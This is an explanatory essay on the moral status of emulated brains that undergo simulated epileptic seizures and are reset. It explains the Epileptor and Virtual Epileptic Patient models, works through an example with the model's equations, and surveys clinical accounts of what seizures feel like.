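# The moral status of emulated minds that have simulated seizures and are reset by changing parameters

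## The question and the terms it needs

Neuroscientists use computer models of the brain to study epilepsy. They can make a model produce the electrical pattern of a seizure, then end it by changing a parameter, loading a saved copy or deleting the run. When the model is only a few equations per brain region, this looks like any other work with equations. But some researchers expect that a sufficiently detailed copy of a brain would have experiences. If they are right, a modeller could one day give someone a seizure and stop it by altering that person, restoring an earlier copy of them or deleting them.

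A modeller has to do little to simulate a seizure. The Virtual Brain is a program that simulates activity across the whole human brain, and its tutorial *Modeling Epilepsy* shows the user how to simulate a seizure in the right temporal lobe. The program divides the brain into 76 regions, each with a number, x0, for how excitable it is. The user sets x0 to −1.6 in three regions deep in the right temporal lobe, including the hippocampus, to −1.8 in two nearby regions, and to −2.4 in all the rest. The user then simulates six seconds of activity, and a seizure appears in the traces.

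Suppose a researcher then sets those five regions to −2.4 as well and runs the model again. The traces now show no seizure. According to *Virtual epilepsy patient cohort*, a study that simulated 53 seizures in models of individual patients, a region can start a seizure by itself only if its x0 is above a critical value of about −2.0. In *Literature-Guided Minimax Optimization of Virtual Epilepsy Neurostimulation*, Liu (2026) lowered x0 in all the regions at once, from −1.6 to −2.1, and slightly changed how strongly the regions influence one another. Together, these changes cut simulated seizure activity by 39.8% in the worst-affected of five virtual patients.

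Could the researcher have wronged anyone by doing this? There are several possible reasons to answer no. The model may be too crude for anyone to be there, or perhaps no computer program could feel anything, however detailed. Perhaps a seizure is not something anyone feels. Or perhaps someone could be there, but turning down a number does them no harm. It matters which reason is right, because a more detailed model would remove only the first.

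### Brain models, emulations and personality models

A brain model is a computer program that calculates the activity of all or part of a nervous system. Models vary widely in their level of detail. The one in the epilepsy tutorial represents a whole brain region as one unit, with no individual neurons. *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model* (2026) describes a much more detailed model of a female fruit fly's brain. It has 139,248 neurons, wired according to a connectome, which is a map of the connections in a real fly's brain.

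A brain model's size is a poor guide to how detailed it is. *CerebroSim* (2026) presents a network of simplified neurons at the scale of the human brain, but the network cannot learn anything because its connections do not change with use. They are fixed because biologists do not yet know enough to set realistic rules for such changes across a whole brain.

An emulation is a brain model detailed enough to reproduce the causal organisation and behaviour of the brain it copies. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, say that it must behave like the original "for the same underlying reasons". At minimum, they require a complete and accurate connectome, many types of cell, connections that grow and disappear, and the chemical systems that adjust how neurons respond. They rated existing models on ten dimensions, and none scored highly on all of them.

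The clearest example of an emulation, a particular person's scanned brain running on a computer, is therefore still hypothetical. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, assume that someone will build one. They expect that it would act just as the original person did and might have a claim to human rights. The nearest thing to a present-day example is a fruit fly. The startup Eon Systems says it has connected a full emulation of a fly's brain, with more than 125,000 neurons, to a simulated body. But the brain part builds on a model that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024, as The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* pointed out, and the company had not released the part that joins brain to body. The 2024 model gives every neuron the same electrical properties, which falls well short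 of what Zanichelli and colleagues ask for.

Lifelike movement also does not settle whether something is an emulation. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected the wiring of a worm's nervous system to the simulated body of a fly and trained an artificial neural network to translate between the two. The result walked very much like a fly, even though it contained no fly brain.

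A personality model is a program that imitates how a person talks and acts without simulating their brain. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on one person's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will most likely make one up. An emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none. A personality model contains no simulated brain activity that could become abnormal, so it could at most describe a seizure or act one out.

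### State, parameters and three kinds of reset

Any model of this sort has a state, parameters, and rules for updating the state. The state is the set of values that change from moment to moment, such as voltages. A parameter is a value that the modeller sets and that governs how the state changes.

In the fly model with 139,248 neurons, each neuron's voltage is part of the state, and the computer recalculates it for every tenth of a millisecond of simulated time. The resting voltage (−52 millivolts), the firing threshold (−45 millivolts) and the effect of a single synapse (0.275 millivolts) are parameters. *Optimization of surgical intervention outside the epileptogenic zone* describes the Epileptor, the set of equations behind the seizures in the tutorial. Its five state variables rise and fall as the seizure comes and goes, while the excitability x0 is a parameter and stays at the value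 the modeller chose.

Some parameters are measured and others are tuned. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026), which reuses the fly parameters in a model of 172,433 neurons, reports that the scientists who first used the synapse value chose it so that a taste of sugar would activate the neuron that moves the fly's feeding tube. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, describes the same constant as the product of trial and error. Calling one setting of a model healthy and another diseased therefore requires caution, because for some parameters the only test of the right value is whether the model then does what the modeller hoped.

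Whether something counts as state or as a parameter also depends on the model. Connection strengths are parameters if they never change, but in a brain that learns, experience changes them constantly, and neuroscientists think memories consist of them. Linssen and Koene therefore warn that mistakes in copying the connections could erase or distort a person's memories. A modeller who adjusts connection strengths in an emulation, thinking of them as settings, may be altering someone's memories.

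"Resetting" a model can mean three different things:

- **Retuning** means changing a model's parameters so that it behaves differently from then on.
- **Restoring** means loading an earlier saved state, which removes everything that happened since.
- **Deletion** means ending a run and keeping no copy from which it could continue.

To see why the difference might matter morally, suppose the model is an emulation of a woman who can suffer, and that she is having a seizure. If the modeller retunes her, she carries on with her memories, but her brain now works differently. This could resemble giving her a drug for epilepsy or changing her character without asking, depending on which parameter the modeller changes and what else it affects. If the modeller restores her from yesterday's copy, she will lose the seizure and the rest of the day from her memory, but any pain she felt will still have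 happened. Deleting her would seem to end her along with the seizure, though that may depend on what makes an emulation the same person over time.

When the researcher with the five regions lowered the number, they retuned the simulation and also started it afresh. In the tutorial, a user who wants to change something copies the earlier simulation, edits its settings and launches a new run, so the quiet run does not continue the seizing one. If the researcher discarded the first run without saving its final state, they also deleted it. A researcher who wanted only to stop the seizure could in principle change x0 halfway through and let the same state run on. The two procedures might look much alike on a plot of brain activity, but starting a new run could replace an emulated person rather than treat them.

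### Seizures, sentience and moral patients

A seizure is an episode of abnormal, excessive or synchronous activity in a brain. A simulated seizure is activity in a brain model that matches the electrical pattern of a seizure. The match can be quite limited. Liu's measure of seizure activity, for instance, is how much one variable fluctuates in each region, averaged over all the regions. It doesn't show whether anyone is distressed.

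Minding something requires sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. People also use "sentience" more broadly, for the capacity to have any experience at all. The narrower sense is more useful here because an experience that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant gives no one an obvious reason to prevent it.

A moral patient, or a being with moral status, is one that can be wronged and whose interests count for its own sake. A rare manuscript is not a moral patient. Burning it might be terrible, but the people wronged would be its owner and readers. Similarly, a researcher who deletes a colleague's brain model may wrong the colleague, but that is a separate question from whether the model itself can be wronged.

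### How the worry arose

People had this worry before there was any model that could plausibly justify it. In April 1998, members of an internet mailing list discussed what the creator of a simulated world would owe to sentient beings inside it. One member proposed saving a copy of each being just before its destruction and restoring the copy somewhere better. Sandberg (1998), in *Re: Ethics of being a Creator*, replied that this might not be easy. The creator would have to decide which version to save if a being had declined slowly, as people with Alzheimer's disease do, and might not be able to tell which beings were sentient.

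Anders Sandberg, who later became a philosopher at Oxford, was then writing simulations of neural networks. He recalls turning off his computer as he left his office one evening and realising that he was also deleting a neural network. Merali, in *What are the ethics of creating new life in a simulated universe?*, dates this to 1999 and reports that he felt a "tinge of bad conscience" and wondered, "Have I just killed a little creation?" In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, which gives no year, he recalls deciding that the network was simpler than the chemistry of the bacteria he stepped on, but that a sufficiently complex one might be worth caring about. Merali says he turned to philosophy after this episode. If the 1999 date is right, the mailing-list post shows that he had already given the subject some thought by then.

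In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) surveys the ethical problems of copying nervous systems into software and proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. He told Live Science in an interview about the paper that emulations can be "stopped, deleted, restored from backups", and that this confuses many ethical systems. Death is usually bad for several reasons, including the suffering it may involve and the permanent end of someone's experience. If an emulation has a backup, shutting it down could involve suffering without permanently ending its experience.

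Meanwhile Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Switzerland, was promising a model that would make the problem real. By 2008 his Blue Brain project had simulated about 10,000 neurons of rat cortex. Markram told Lehrer (2008), in *Out of the Blue*, that a whole brain would "do everything" if his team built it right. When Lehrer asked whether that included self-consciousness, Markram replied, "When I say everything, I mean everything."

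Some years later Markram was leading the Human Brain Project, a European programme that began in 2013 and aimed to simulate the human brain. At a conference in Montreal, another neuroscientist, Albert Gjedde, asked him, if the simulated brain became conscious, "are you allowed to turn it off?" Markram replied that the rights of such a simulation were a topic for the ethics part of the project, according to The McGill Daily's *Simulating the human brain*. This didn't answer the question, but the project did employ philosophers. Segerdahl (2014) names Kathinka Evers, of a research ethics centre in Uppsala, as the leader of its philosophical work.

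The latest debate began in September 2026, when Google and its partners released a connectome of a male fruit fly and hobbyists connected it to video games. *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* (Leong, 2026) reports that in one version of the shooting game Doom, the program punished the simulated fly for taking damage by sending a pulse to two dopamine-releasing cells. Some onlookers talked of torture. Mineault, a neuroscientist, replied that nobody had uploaded a fly and that these simulations are not conscious.

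Webb (2026), in *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome*, agreed that the simulated fly is unlikely to be sentient but still felt queasy. Webb traced the feeling to a lack of respect, both for the living animal behind the data and for sentient software that might one day descend from it. This concern is reasonable, but it is about the character and habits of the people running the simulation. Unlike the question about the seizing brain model, it doesn't require that anyone be harmed.

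### The chain of questions

Whether there is a victim depends on four further questions.

A simulated seizure may not be a real one, because a program can reproduce the traces of a seizure without reproducing the tissue activity that causes them. How much this matters depends on how the model generates its seizure and on what happens inside it when the parameter x0 goes down. The main case is the Virtual Epileptic Patient, a method of building such models from a patient's own brain scans.

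Whether a simulated seizure is felt depends on two questions that people tend to conflate. The first is how seizures affect the experience of a person who certainly has experiences, and whether that person can suffer during them. The second is whether a computer emulation can feel anything. According to functionalism, mental states depend on how a system is organised and not on what it is made of, so a good enough emulation would feel what the original brain felt. Opponents think that it might feel nothing while behaving in exactly the same way.

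The question is whether an emulated mind is a moral patient. Sentience is the most popular criterion for moral status, but not the only one. Answering the question requires assessing existing brain models against these criteria.

And what does the reset do? Retuning, restoring and deletion each need an answer of their own.

A "no" to one of these questions does not always settle the others. If nothing in the model is a moral patient, the modeller can retune, restore and delete the model without wronging it. But if an emulation is a moral patient and feels nothing during its seizure, the seizure may not harm it, but deleting the run to stop the seizure may still do so.

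## How a brain model has a seizure and how changing a parameter stops it

A brain model has a seizure when its activity switches from one stable pattern to another. A public-address system does something similar when it howls. At low volume, a noise that reaches the microphone comes out of the loudspeaker, returns to the microphone a little weaker, and dies away. Above a certain volume, it returns stronger each time and builds into a howl. Raising the volume past that threshold is enough to cause the howl, and lowering it again stops it.

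The public-address system and the brain model are both dynamical systems, meaning that their states change over time according to a fixed rule. *Dynamotypes for Dummies* (Sheckler, Kish and colleagues, 2025), a tutorial on simulating seizures, explains two ideas that help show how a seizure starts and stops. An attractor is a state, or a repeating loop of states, that a system moves towards and returns to after a small push. Silence is an attractor for the public-address system at low volume. A bifurcation occurs when varying a parameter makes an attractor appear, disappear or become unstable, which changes the kind of behaviour the system shows. On this account, a seizure starts when brain activity leaves a resting attractor for an oscillating one, and it ends when the activity goes back.

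In patients, seizures start and stop without anyone adjusting a parameter. A model of epilepsy therefore needs a slow variable that drifts until the resting state becomes unstable, then drifts back until the seizure ends. *Seizure recruitment properties are dependent upon dynamotype* describes this as a fast rhythm that governs neural activity during the seizure and a slower process that governs the switching between rest and seizure.

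### The Epileptor

Viktor Jirsa, a neuroscientist in Marseille, and colleagues published a model of this kind, the Epileptor, in 2014. Two of its five state variables are fast and produce the rapid discharges of a seizure. Two slower ones produce the larger "spike-and-wave" shapes that doctors see on recordings. The fifth, z, is the slowest. *Computational Modeling of Seizure Dynamics Using Coupled Neuronal Networks* gives its time scale as tens of seconds.

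The fast pair of variables switches a region between rest and seizure. *Bifurcations and bursting in the Epileptor* explains that, over a range of z, the pair has both a stable resting point and a stable oscillation, so a region can be either quiet or seizing. A quiet region stays quiet until z drifts out of that range at one end, and a seizing region keeps seizing until z drifts out at the other.

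z does not stand for any single substance. According to *Virtual epilepsy patient cohort*, it mimics slow changes during a seizure, such as those in oxygen, energy use and the potassium outside the cells. The parameter x0, the excitability from the tutorial, affects how low z sinks while the region rests. If x0 is high enough, z sinks so far that the resting state disappears.

### A worked example with two variables

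Olmi, Petkoski and colleagues (2019), in *Controlling seizure propagation in large-scale brain networks*, use a version with only two variables, which is simple enough to work through by hand. For a region with no neighbours, the equations are:

dx/dt = 1 − x³ − 2x² − z + 3.1

dz/dt = (4(x − x0) − z) / 2857

Here dx/dt and dz/dt are the rates at which x and z change. Dividing by 2857 makes z change far more slowly than x. This version leaves out the rapid oscillation, so a seizure appears as a high value of x and rest as a low one.

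A region is at a resting point if neither variable is changing. For x, this means that z = 4.1 − x³ − 2x², and for z, it means that z = 4(x − x0). With x0 at −2.5, both hold when x is about −1.69 and z about 3.22. A small nudge to x grows or shrinks at a rate of −3x² − 4x, which at this point is about −1.8. Because the rate is negative, the nudge dies away and the region stays quiet. *Dynamical Mechanisms of Interictal Resting-State Functional Connectivity in Epilepsy* also sets x0 to −2.5 for a resting brain with no epileptic activity, though in an extended version of the model.

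When x0 is −1.6, the only point that satisfies both equations has x at about −0.75 and z at about 3.40. Small disturbances there grow at a rate of about 1.3, so the region cannot settle.

The changeover happens where the rate is zero, at x = −4/3. There z is about 2.91, and the equation for z gives x0 = x − z/4, or about −2.06. Published thresholds are close to this. *Effects of the spatial resolution of the Virtual Epileptic Patient* gives −2.05, Olmi and colleagues use −2.1, and *Virtual epilepsy patient cohort* gives about −2.0, though that figure varies with how the regions connect.

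A region at −1.6 cannot settle, so it alternates between seizures and quiet spells. Just after a seizure, x is at −2 and z is at 4.1. While x is low, z falls and x creeps upwards. When z drops below 2.91, x can no longer stay low and jumps to about 0.67, which starts the next seizure. While x is high, z climbs. When z passes 4.1, x can no longer stay high and falls back to −2, which ends the seizure. Each seizure lasts about 780 units of model time and each quiet spell about 870, so the region has a seizure roughly every 1,650 units for as long as the program runs.

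Seizures become rarer as x0 falls toward the threshold. In *Perturbations both trigger and delay seizures*, which analyses the same pair of equations, a full cycle takes about 2,182 time units when x0 is −2.

Suppose a modeller intervenes just after a seizure has begun. They can lower the region's x0 to −2.5, restore a state saved during a quiet period, or do both.

| What the modeller does | The current seizure | Afterwards |
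|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Lasts about 780 units | Seizures recur every 1,650 units or so |
| Retunes x0 to −2.5 | Lasts about 430 units | The region stays quiet |
| Restores a quiet state, leaving x0 at −1.6 | Ends at once | The next seizure comes within about 870 units |
| Restores a quiet state and retunes x0 to −2.5 | Ends at once | The region stays quiet |

Lowering x0 does not end the seizure immediately because x0 appears only in the equation for z. The change leaves x where it was, and the seizure continues until z reaches 4.1, which now happens sooner. If anyone did suffer during such a seizure, a modeller who lowered x0 and waited would leave them in it for more than half its usual length.

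Restoring a saved state replaces the values of x and z but keeps the equations and parameters that led to the seizure. The two equations contain no randomness, so a state saved 400 time units before a seizure will lead to the same seizure 400 units after each time the modeller reloads it. In a model with random noise, the next seizure might come earlier or later, but with x0 at −1.6 the region still has no stable resting state.

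The full Epileptor also shows behaviour that the two-variable version cannot. *The Epileptor Model*, a mathematical analysis, links the full model to refractory status epilepticus, a seizure that continues despite treatment, and to depolarization block, in which neurons are too strongly excited to fire. *A unified physiological framework of transitions between seizures* reports that experiments confirmed the model's predicted transitions between these conditions. A modeller who changes a parameter and sees the discharges stop should therefore check what has replaced them, because neurons in depolarization block are silent without being at rest.

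### From one region to a virtual patient

A whole-brain model joins many such regions. Olmi and colleagues do this by adding a term to the equation for z. For a region with one neighbour, it becomes:

dz/dt = (4(x − x0) − z − K(xn − x)) / 2857

Here xn is the neighbour's value of x, and K is the strength of the connection, scaled so that the strongest connection in the brain is 1. When the neighbour seizes, xn rises well above x. The new term then lowers z, which brings the region closer to its own seizure.

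A region with x0 at −2.2 stays quiet if left alone. If its neighbour is seizing, with xn at 0.5, and K is 0.5, then near the threshold the pull on z has the same effect as raising the region's x0 by about 0.23, to −1.97. That is above −2.06, so the region joins the seizure. A region at −2.5 with the same neighbour would act as if its x0 were −2.27 and stay quiet.

Epilepsy researchers sort brain regions into three groups, which *Parameter estimation in a whole-brain network model of epilepsy* defines by their excitability, x0. Regions in the epileptogenic zone start seizures on their own, regions in the propagation zone join in when others seize, and healthy regions do neither. Whether a region belongs to the propagation zone or is healthy depends on its connections as well as on x0, so no single x0 threshold separates these two groups across the whole brain, according to *Effects of the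 spatial resolution of the Virtual Epileptic Patient*.

The Virtual Epileptic Patient uses this scheme to model a particular person. Jirsa and colleagues introduced it in 2017 with the case of a patient whose seizures involved both temporal lobes, as Triebkorn explains in *The Local Epileptor*, a lecture on the method. It is meant to help people with epilepsy that drugs do not control. Surgeons can try to remove the tissue where the seizures start, but about half of these operations fail, usually because the doctors have missed some of it.

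To build a virtual patient, the team first takes an MRI scan and divides the brain into regions. Diffusion MRI traces the bundles of fibres between regions and supplies the connection strengths. The patient already has electrodes deep in the brain to record seizures, and a CT scan shows where they are. The team then uses Bayesian inference, a statistical method for working back from data to its likely causes, to estimate how excitable each region must be to produce the recorded seizures. Each region gets a score between 0 and 1, which the team converts to an x0 between −2.2 and −1.2. A score above about 0.2 therefore puts a region past the threshold. According to MedicalExpo e-Magazine's *Neuroscience*, an article based on an interview with Jirsa, this takes about 48 hours once the scans are done.

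The team can then test operations on the model. Olmi and colleagues modeled the brains of 15 patients, dividing each into 88 regions, and looked for the fewest connections a surgeon would have to cut to stop a seizure from spreading. In every model, cutting one or a few was enough. The region where the seizure began would still have an x0 above the threshold, so in the model it would go on having seizures by itself. But symptoms often appear only once a seizure spreads, so confining it could still help the patient a great deal.

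Jirsa often points out that surgeons can operate on a person's brain only once, but on the digital twin "a thousand times". Each operation on the twin retunes the model by changing x0 or K.

### How well the virtual patients match real ones

Physics World's *Virtual brain helps improve the outcome of epilepsy surgery* describes a 29-year-old woman with epilepsy in her left frontal lobe. A virtual model of her brain traced her seizures to three regions, two of which her doctors had identified. Surgeons removed those two, but her seizures came back a couple of weeks later. They eventually operated again to remove the third region, and five months later she was still free of seizures.

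*Delineating epileptogenic networks using brain imaging data and personalized modeling*, the main validation study, applied the method to the records of 53 patients. Doctors had also flagged about 60% of the regions the method flagged, and when the two disagreed, the regions were usually close together. These disagreements are hard to interpret because nobody knows for certain where a patient's seizures start. Some disagreement is also necessary for the method to be useful, since its purpose is to find what doctors miss.

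Surgical outcomes provide a better test. For 25 patients who had surgery, the researchers measured the share of flagged regions that the surgeon had left in place. It averaged 2.8% in patients whose seizures stopped and 40.7% in patients whose seizures continued. This difference would be expected if the model had found the tissue responsible, but it is not conclusive. A surgeon who removes more tissue will leave fewer flagged regions behind, whatever the model flags, and may also be more likely to stop the seizures.

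*Virtual epilepsy patient cohort* compares 53 simulated seizures from 30 virtual patients with recordings from the real patients, looking at which electrodes picked up the seizure and when. As a control, the researchers simulated 15 more seizures after giving virtual patients the excitability values of someone else in the group. The simulations with the patient's own values matched the recordings significantly better on all four main measures.

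So the patient's own excitability values matter, but the researchers had estimated them from the patient's recorded seizures, so some resemblance between the simulated and recorded seizures is unsurprising. A more demanding test uses seizures that doctors sometimes trigger before surgery by passing a small current through the electrodes. The researchers simulated 16 of these seizures from 14 patients, using excitability values estimated from the patients' spontaneous seizures. The simulations again beat the control on three measures, but they were no better at predicting where the seizure would spread.

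To simulate the current, the researchers changed m, an Epileptor parameter that affects how stable the seizure state is, from a fixed setting into a variable that is part of the model's state. During stimulation m slowly rises, and the seizure begins when it crosses a threshold. In tests on seven patients, currents weaker than the real one produced no seizure, and stronger ones produced longer seizures. The researchers had adjusted the model to make the real current trigger a seizure, so only the results for the other currents count as predictions.

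*Thirty New Personalised ‘Virtual Brain Twins’ Offer Ground Truth for Epilepsy Research*, a summary by EBRAINS, the European research network that hosts the data, calls the twins a reliable tool for predicting the results of surgery. That goes further than the study, which tested whether the simulated signals look like the recorded ones. The study reports that the simulations captured features of the recordings only to a certain extent.

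A clinical trial called EPINOV is testing whether patients do better when surgeons plan operations with a virtual model. The trial enrolled 356 patients at 12 French centres and randomly assigned them to have surgery planned with or without the model, according to the Institut de Neurosciences des Systèmes, in *Closing Ceremony of RHU-EPINOV project*. By November 2023 the team had produced 166 reports on individual patients. At a conference in December 2025, Jirsa presented first insights from the trial, according to EBRAINS's *EPINOV Clinical Trial*, and a colleague described two cases. In one, the model indicated that a smaller operation could have stopped the patient's seizures. The model was the only evidence for this, because the surgeon had performed the larger operation. It is not yet known whether patients do better, as EBRAINS expected the evaluation phase to end in late 2026, with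 the analysis to follow.

### Models built from neurons

The Epileptor has seizures because its designers looked for equations that would produce them. When designers build a model from individual neurons, they instead describe the cells and their connections, and then find out what the network does.

In *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (2015), Henry Markram and colleagues at the Blue Brain project simulated a tiny piece of rat cortex with about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. They varied the calcium level in the simulated fluid around the cells, which affects how reliably synapses pass on signals. At the high level often used in experiments on brain slices, the neurons fired together in bursts that spread across the whole network. When the team lowered the calcium towards the level in a living brain, the neurons abruptly switched to firing independently.

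Bursts in a tiny piece of cortex are not necessarily seizures, but the Blue Brain result shows that changing a single parameter can switch a detailed network into a different regime, as it does in the Epileptor, even though nobody wrote an equation for the bursts. The parameter is the level of calcium outside the cells. In a living brain, that level is part of the brain's state, and it is one of the things that shift as a seizure approaches.

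*Arbor-TVB* (Hater, Courson and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches by linking The Virtual Brain to Arbor, a program that simulates individual neurons. A modeller can replace one region of a whole-brain model with a population of simulated neurons, start a seizure there, and watch it spread through regions that are each represented by a few equations. The two programs exchange activity as they run. If the level of detail matters morally, different parts of the same simulated seizure could matter to different degrees.

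### Runaway excitation

Anyone who builds a network of neurons is likely to produce something like a seizure by accident. Most neurons in the cortex excite the neurons they connect to, and many of those connect back. If each spike triggers 1.1 more on average, 100 spikes become nearly 12,000 after 50 rounds, whereas at 0.9 fewer than one is left. A small error in the strength of the synapses can therefore determine whether a network goes silent or fires as fast as its cells allow.

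Real brains prevent runaway activity with inhibitory neurons, which quieten the cells they connect to, and with many processes that adjust connections when activity gets too high or too low. A model may lack these adjusting processes, and its modeller has to choose how strong the inhibition is. The cortex has about four excitatory neurons for each inhibitory one. If they all fire at the same rate and connect equally widely, each inhibitory synapse has to be about four times as strong as an excitatory one for inhibition to cancel excitation. Experiments rarely provide these strengths for every type of cell, so the modeller guesses them, runs the network, sees its activity grow out of control, and turns a parameter down.

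Modellers treat a simulated seizure as a bug, and few people would think to count how many times it happened. That is reasonable for existing models. But the builders of the first human emulation would presumably have to tune it too. The early runs could be the most like seizures, and the builders would delete those runs most quickly.

### What the patient models leave out

The virtual patients are far from being emulations. Each one in the 2025 cohort has 162 regions, which represent about 16 square centimetres of cortex each on average. An area that size in a human brain contains roughly a hundred million neurons. The model replaces all of them with one Epileptor, so fewer than a thousand numbers describe the state of the whole virtual brain at any moment.

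The virtual patients have no memories either. Their connection strengths come from a scan and never change, so nothing that happens in the model has a lasting effect. In the worked example, at x0 = −1.6, the region ends each cycle with the same x and z that it had at the start, so its state is the same after one seizure as after a thousand. Restoring an earlier state of such a region only moves it to another point in the cycle.

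The cohort study's virtual patients also have no bodies or behaviour. They produce electrical signals at simulated electrodes. A real seizure may make someone stare, fall, jerk or lose track of a conversation, and doctors use these outward signs to work out where in the brain it started. The study did not consider these signs.

Even the electrical match is little evidence of what causes the activity. Sheckler and colleagues stress that models of this kind are deliberately independent of mechanism. Many different faults in the brain can produce seizures with the same dynamics, and only the variable that reproduces the voltage has an obvious biological counterpart. *Virtual brain models* (D'Angelo, Gandini Wheeler-Kingshott and colleagues, 2026) still treats it as an open question whether the parameters of such models correspond to real physiological features. This independence from mechanism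 is useful for medicine, because the same equations can describe patients whose epilepsy has different causes. But it also means that a perfect match to a patient's recording would be weak evidence that the model shares whatever in the patient's brain gives rise to experience.

The people who work on these models do not think they have built a mind. At the 2025 conference, Lia Domide, whose company helps to develop the technology, told EBRAINS that people now see the digital twin as an ethical "guinea pig" rather than an avatar that steals your soul. It is presumably ethical because it feels nothing. Jirsa told MedicalExpo e-Magazine that the method shows how activity changes across the brain, but that "brain activation is not cognition" and the link between them is still debated.

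## What a seizure does to experience

A person having a seizure may feel terror or bliss, smell something strange, or feel nothing. Even if an emulation felt exactly what the original person would feel, whether it suffered during a seizure would depend on where in the brain the seizure started and how far it spread.

Doctors cannot observe a patient's experience, so they rely on memory and behaviour. *Updated classification of epileptic seizures* (Beniczky, Trinka and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current rules of the International League Against Epilepsy, an association of specialists. A patient counts as conscious during a seizure if they can remember it afterwards and could respond normally while it lasted. If either ability is impaired, the seizure is classed as one with impaired consciousness. This works well in a clinic, but a patient could fail both tests and still feel something.

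The classification also excludes events that appear only on electrical recordings, so it would not cover a virtual patient's seizure.

### The main types of seizure

A focal seizure starts in one hemisphere of the brain. Patients who stay conscious can usually describe what it was like. Beniczky and colleagues give the example of a 22-year-old man who feels flushed and notices the hair on his arms standing up. Doctors call a seizure's first symptoms an aura if only the patient can notice them. An aura usually lasts less than half a minute, and it may be the whole seizure or the start of a larger one.

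Greyson, Fountain and colleagues (2014), in *Out-of-body experiences associated with seizures*, interviewed 100 patients about what they felt during seizures. Fifty-five could recall something, mostly in brief fragments. They described flashing lights, a smell of sulphur or watermelon, voices that seemed far away, and single words repeating in their thoughts. Fear and sadness were common. A pooled analysis of 11 studies, *Non-ictal, interictal and ictal déjà vu*, estimates that 22% of people with epilepsy have déjà vu during seizures.

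In a focal seizure with impaired consciousness, the patient may stare, chew or fumble with objects, and fail to answer when spoken to. Patients often remember the aura and nothing after it, but some who cannot respond remember more. One woman in the League's examples feels that familiar music is playing and hears people talking, but can't make out what they are saying. She does not react when someone touches her. A graduate student told Greyson and colleagues that during such seizures she could not speak or understand writing, and felt that she was floating above her body. This alarmed her because she feared that something might happen to her body while she was not in control of it.

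Absence seizures are brief spells of staring, most typical of children, who can have hundreds in a day. They start and stop abruptly, and patients usually have little to report and are poor at noticing them. Pizarro, O'Sullivan and Walker (2023), in *How accurately do adult patients report their absence seizures?*, compared 759 absences reported by 42 adults with recordings of their brain activity. Only 24% matched a seizure. Consciousness does not always disappear completely. According to *Interruption of rat absence seizures by auditory stimulation*, some children can carry on with a task during an absence.

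In a tonic-clonic seizure, the body stiffens and then jerks rhythmically. *A practical guide to the updated seizure classification 2025* explains that these seizures impair consciousness by definition, though to varying degrees. They are among the seizures that patients remember least, but some begin as focal seizures, and the patient may remember that part. In one of the League's examples, an eight-year-old boy sees coloured dots and stripes on his left, but remembers nothing of the convulsion that follows. Tonic-clonic seizures cause more illness and death than any other type, and are the main risk factor for sudden unexpected death in epilepsy.

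### Fear, pain and bliss

Fear is the most common unpleasant feeling that a seizure itself produces. *The localization and lateralization of fear aura and its surgical prognostic value* (Cao, Cui and colleagues, 2022) found it in the auras of 31 of 146 surgical patients, or 21%. Figures from other studies range from 7% to 36%, depending on which patients they included. Cao and colleagues counted only sudden fear without a context, and excluded fear of the coming seizure. The abnormal brain activity seems to produce this fear directly, so an accurate copy of that activity would presumably also frighten an emulated mind that could feel.

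Pain is less common. Garcez, Marques and colleagues (2020), in *Paroxysmal pain as the only presentation of focal epilepsy*, put it at 0.2% to 2.8% of patients, while *A rare but treatable cause of recurrent chest pain* gives 0.2% to 23.6%. The wider range may reflect differences in how people perceive pain, and patients may not mention it because other symptoms usually accompany it. The pain can be severe. Patients in *Somatosensory Auras in Epilepsy* describe burning, throbbing or a sensation of tearing muscle. Garcez and colleagues used epilepsy drugs to control sudden, excruciating pain in the right arm and face of a man with a brain tumour.

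A few people have seizures that begin with bliss. Picard (2023), in *Ecstatic or Mystical Experience through Epilepsy*, describes patients who feel complete certainty, physical well-being and unity with everything around them, often with a sense that time has stopped. Dostoevsky had such seizures and gave them to characters in his novels. A 2016 review found only 52 cases, but Picard thinks there are more, because patients struggle to describe the experience and worry that doctors will think they are mentally ill. Some patients are reluctant to take their medication because they enjoy the feeling, according to *Ecstatic and gelastic seizures related to the hypothalamus*.

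Whether a seizure feels terrifying or blissful seems to depend on where in the brain it occurs. *Ecstatic Epileptic Seizures* describes a 23-year-old woman whose doctors had placed electrodes in her brain before surgery. When they stimulated the front of her insula, a fold of cortex that helps to monitor the state of the body, she felt the same pleasant floating as in her seizures. When they stimulated her amygdala, which is closely involved in fear, she felt anxious. In *Induction of ecstatic phenomena via insular direct electrical stimulation*, Picard, Mulatti and colleagues report that stimulating the insula also produced ecstatic states in three patients who had never had ecstatic seizures. Many other patients feel no ecstasy when doctors stimulate that region.

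It therefore matters which regions a modeller makes excitable. The seizure in the Virtual Brain tutorial starts deep in the right temporal lobe. In Cao and colleagues' study, 15 of the 69 patients with temporal lobe epilepsy whose seizures stopped after surgery had experienced fear auras. If someone made the same regions excitable in an emulation that could feel, fear would be a realistic possibility.

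### After the seizure and between seizures

Most patients do not return to normal as soon as the seizure ends. The aftermath typically lasts between 5 and 30 minutes, according to *Breaking the seizure cycle*, a Belgian guide to treating convulsions in children. *Postictal status and clinical variables in adults with epilepsy* (Agostinho and Tedrus, 2025) asked 70 adults and their families about the aftermath. Fifty-nine of the adults had symptoms, which lasted more than half an hour in 22 of them. Thirty were confused, 25 had mood changes and 19 had headaches. *High prevalence of headaches in patients with epilepsy* (Wang, Lang and colleagues, 2014) surveyed 1,109 patients and found that 34% got headaches after seizures. *Epileptic seizures* gives average durations of 14 hours for these headaches and about 12 days for depression and anxiety after a seizure.

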